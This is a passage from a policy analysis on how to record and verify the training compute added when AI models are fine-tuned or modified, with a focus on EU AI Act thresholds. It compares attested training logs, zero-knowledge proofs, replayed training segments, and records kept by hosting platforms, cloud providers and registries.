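A false compute figure is harder to produce if the modifier doesn't write the record alone. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which cloud providers help keep the record. Trusted hardware can sign a statement about the software running on it, which helps confirm that nobody has tampered with the computing environment. The provider's software then hashes the inputs and outputs of each step, signs the result and adds it to a public log.

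Recording the inputs makes it harder to hide an earlier step. Suppose B's maker trains R privately on 900 billion tokens and does only the last 100 billion under observation. The observed step then starts from the privately trained model instead of R, and that model's hash matches no known record. The maker could avoid this only by doing all the training elsewhere and signing an ordinary, unobserved record.

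These systems would need small changes to count compute. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the facts that a signed training record should contain, including the type of chip and the start and end times. The list omits the number of chips, which is needed to calculate compute from hardware use. The record would also store the chip type as a hash, so a reader could confirm a value they had been told but couldn't read it directly.

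*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that runs the training itself and then signs a bill of materials. Users can't run their own code on it, because they could use that code to falsify the record. The platform offers only approved procedures for small classification and regression tasks, and its developers describe it as a reference architecture, not a finished service. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. The ban on users' own code would seriously restrict work on open language models, since many people who modify these models write or adapt their own training scripts.

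### Proving the training afterwards

Cryptography could in principle replace the observer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using one to show that a model came from a particular public base model through a declared training procedure on a fixed dataset. The declared procedure includes the number of passes through the data, so such a proof could establish the D in 6PD. It wouldn't cover the compute used to generate the dataset. *ZKPROV* (2025) also links a fine-tune to its base model and an authorised dataset, but its purpose is to establish where the data came from.

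In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of a full training run too computationally demanding for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on sequences of text, without revealing its weights. The computation this proof requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so the method is practical, but it can't be used to count training compute.

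In their timings, proofs of the operations covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. If a proof takes 100 seconds for a model of R's size and covers 512 tokens, proving just the forward passes for A's 100 million tokens would take more than seven months on the same equipment, and for B's trillion tokens about 6,000 years. More efficient proofs might eventually make this feasible for A, but that seems unlikely for B, whose step matters much more to the total.

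A check that takes less compute is to repeat part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) suggests repeating only a few segments and using less compute-intensive tests on the rest, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights.

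If B's maker saved the weights after every billion tokens, an inspector could repeat 10 of the 1,000 segments for 1% of the original compute. If the maker declared only 600 million tokens per segment to make B's compute look smaller, every segment would be wrong, and repeating any of them would probably reveal it. If the maker left 400 segments out of the transcript, the weights would change abruptly at the gap. Repeating 10 of the remaining segments at random would probably miss that change, but the tests that use less compute should find it.

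The inspector needs the training data, which developers may not want to hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating the segments in a data centre that both sides trust. It also describes chips that occasionally log a hash of the weights they hold, which it rates as moderately feasible within one to five years. Such measures make sense for very large training runs and the few modifications of B's size, but not for fine-tunes like A, which many people make.

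### Who could keep the record?

| Record keeper | What it can observe | What it misses | Cost to small developers | Privacy objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier | its own data, token count and chosen parents | errors in ancestors' records | minutes per model, or almost nothing if software writes the record | reveals the parents, the scale of training and perhaps the modifier's identity |
| Hosting platform | files, hashes, upload dates and accounts | the training itself, private models and other sites | an extra step for each upload | the platform could link accounts to real people |
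| Cloud provider | the customer and the chip-hours | parent models, the purpose of the work and customers' own hardware | low for billing records, higher if customers must use approved software | monitoring of confidential work |
| Public registry | whatever others submit | anything they leave out | another form, possibly in several countries | competitors can see a company's plans |

Of the possible record keepers, normally only the modifier knows how many tokens a step used. Training software usually has the number already, so the easiest solution is for the software to write the record. Hugging Face gained roughly 70,000 models a month between February and July 2026. A five-minute form for each would take uploaders nearly 6,000 hours a month, mostly for models that hardly anyone downloads. But modifiers also have the strongest motive to underreport compute, so someone else has to check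 at least the large steps.

A platform can check some of the record without seeing the training. It can confirm that the hashes match the uploaded files and compare the weights with those of the stated parents. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that model sites verify signatures between upload and download, and says they could reject suspicious models. But a platform can't tell whether B's compute figure is right. And if it refused every upload without a record, people could publish elsewhere.

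EU law gives platforms little reason to take on this work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have a provider's duties for models its users upload.

Cloud providers have the best independent evidence about compute. B's training would take about 27,000 hours on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. A bill for 27,000 hours shows that the maker used at most about twice B's declared compute on that service, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. It doesn't show how much of that compute went into B, since some of the time may have gone to failed experiments or to running a finished model for customers. To find out, the provider would have to inspect the customer's work, which many companies would consider a breach of confidentiality.

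Cloud records would also miss anyone who used their own hardware. Small omissions matter little. One modification took the equivalent of less than three hours on an H100, so missing thousands like it would hardly change any total. Companies that own thousands of chips are the more serious gap.

A public registry relies on information from others, but it can cover every platform and keep records after a model's owner deletes the files. It could also partly address the privacy objection by keeping compute figures confidential and showing modifiers only whether a planned model would exceed a threshold. A sensible division of labour would be for the modifier's software to write the record, the platform to check the files and the registry to store the record. An investigator would then ask for cloud bills or a training transcript only when a modification used enough compute to matter.

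### Hacker and Holweg's two databases

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose two voluntary databases. In the first, providers of general-purpose models would deposit the original, unmodified weights. The AI Act's existing database contains only descriptions of high-risk AI systems. Hacker and Holweg argue that storing models is feasible, since each takes up gigabytes to terabytes, but that training datasets are too large and sensitive to store.

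A deposited reference copy of the original model would help investigators decide who is responsible for harm. If a modified model gives dangerous advice, an investigator could put the same questions to the original. If the original gives the same advice, its provider is probably responsible. Otherwise, the modifier probably is. Hacker and Holweg suggest encouraging deposits by having courts presume the original provider at fault when no reference copy exists. This would require new legislation. Providers could rebut the presumption with documents, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement.

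People who modify models could enter the "core features" of the result in the second database. Hacker and Holweg expect it to improve traceability and let developers share safety information, but they don't specify a field for compute. They also don't attach a legal advantage to this database, as they do to the first. Registering would show a commitment to responsible practice, which may appeal to a company with business customers but probably not to an anonymous uploader.

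The first database would help with adding up compute mainly by serving as an archive. R's weights are already public, but if R's developer deleted them, a deposited copy would still be available for comparison. The second database could record the lineage if it required parent hashes and a FLOP figure, though a voluntary registry would probably have the same gaps as today's voluntary parent labels.

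Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that their wider compliance plan, which includes risk analysis and testing both the original and the modified model, could be prohibitive for small companies. Small firms that mainly customise existing models could instead examine the likely effects on everyone concerned, follow an established code of conduct and fill in documentation templates, but they would remain liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg don't estimate the cost of the registry alone. It should be far lower than the cost of testing, unless registry entries become evidence and companies have to pay lawyers to review them.

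Open-source developers, including Hugging Face's policy staff, don't appear to have replied publicly to this proposal. The closest thing to a reply is an earlier guide on Hugging Face's site, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), which welcomes the Act's exemptions for open models because they remove requirements that would be "redundant or impractical". Developers who share that view would probably object to a compulsory form for every fine-tune, but might accept a record that their software writes for them.

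The guide also says that the Act doesn't apply to models developed solely for scientific research, and that its rules for providers probably don't cover hobbyists who share models non-commercially. If a registry used the same boundaries, a company could build on a research group's model whose training nobody had been required to record.

### A private step

Suppose again that B's maker sells B to a company without publishing it, and the company fine-tunes it and releases C. B's maker could still publish B's record, because a hash doesn't reveal the weights. C's record would link to B's, and the compute total would be correct. If B's maker refused, an honest record for C would contain a parent hash that matched no published record. A regulator would at least know that a record was missing and whom to ask.

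C's maker could falsely name R as the parent. C would then probably be further from R than a fine-tune on 100 million tokens should be, but distance is weak evidence. An observed training run would be stronger evidence, since its input would not match R.

A model sold privately still falls under the AI Act, because the Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as placing it on the market. But B's maker used only 6.7% of R's compute, well under the one-third criterion, so it has no provider duties to which a record requirement could be added. The law would need a separate duty to keep records, with a much lower threshold than the duties that depend on those records.

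### A modifier outside the jurisdiction

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they live. But a record requirement would be hard to enforce against an individual abroad, particularly if the regulator knows only a username. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of most open-source models are exempt.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes the model's provider. A record rule could work in the same way and make whoever brings a model into the EU responsible for obtaining the missing records.

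A small French company that fine-tunes a foreign model may have no way to make the model's developer disclose how much compute it used. Banning the company from using the model would be harsh, but treating the missing compute as zero would reward developers who keep no records. The regulator could let the company use a cautious outside estimate, and replace it if the developer later provided a better figure. This would encourage people to build on models with complete records without ruling out other models.

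### A parent older than the records

Most of today's root models would have no signed record when a scheme began, and some of their developers may no longer exist. Anyone else could write the record by hashing R's published files, estimating its compute and signing the estimate as their own. The G7's list already distinguishes whoever writes a bill of materials from the model's producer, and lets the writer mark some entries as unknown. The Coalition for Secure AI expects such gaps and recommends preserving whatever part of the chain people can still verify.

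An estimate for R within a factor of 3 would put its compute anywhere from 2.4 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The width of that range is about forty times B's whole contribution, so the total would remain uncertain even with exact records for later steps. Those records would still show how much compute people had added since the scheme began, which is the most important figure for a limit on successive modifications.

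According to the guide on Hugging Face, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Even then, compute figures are unlikely for most older open models because of the open-source exemption.

An exemption for old models would also give people a reason to pass off new models as old. Platforms could prevent much of this by publishing a list of the hashes of every model they held on the starting date. A model missing from the list would need a record or other proof of its age. Owners of private models could register their hashes before the deadline without revealing the weights, but owners who missed the deadline would have trouble proving when they had trained their models.
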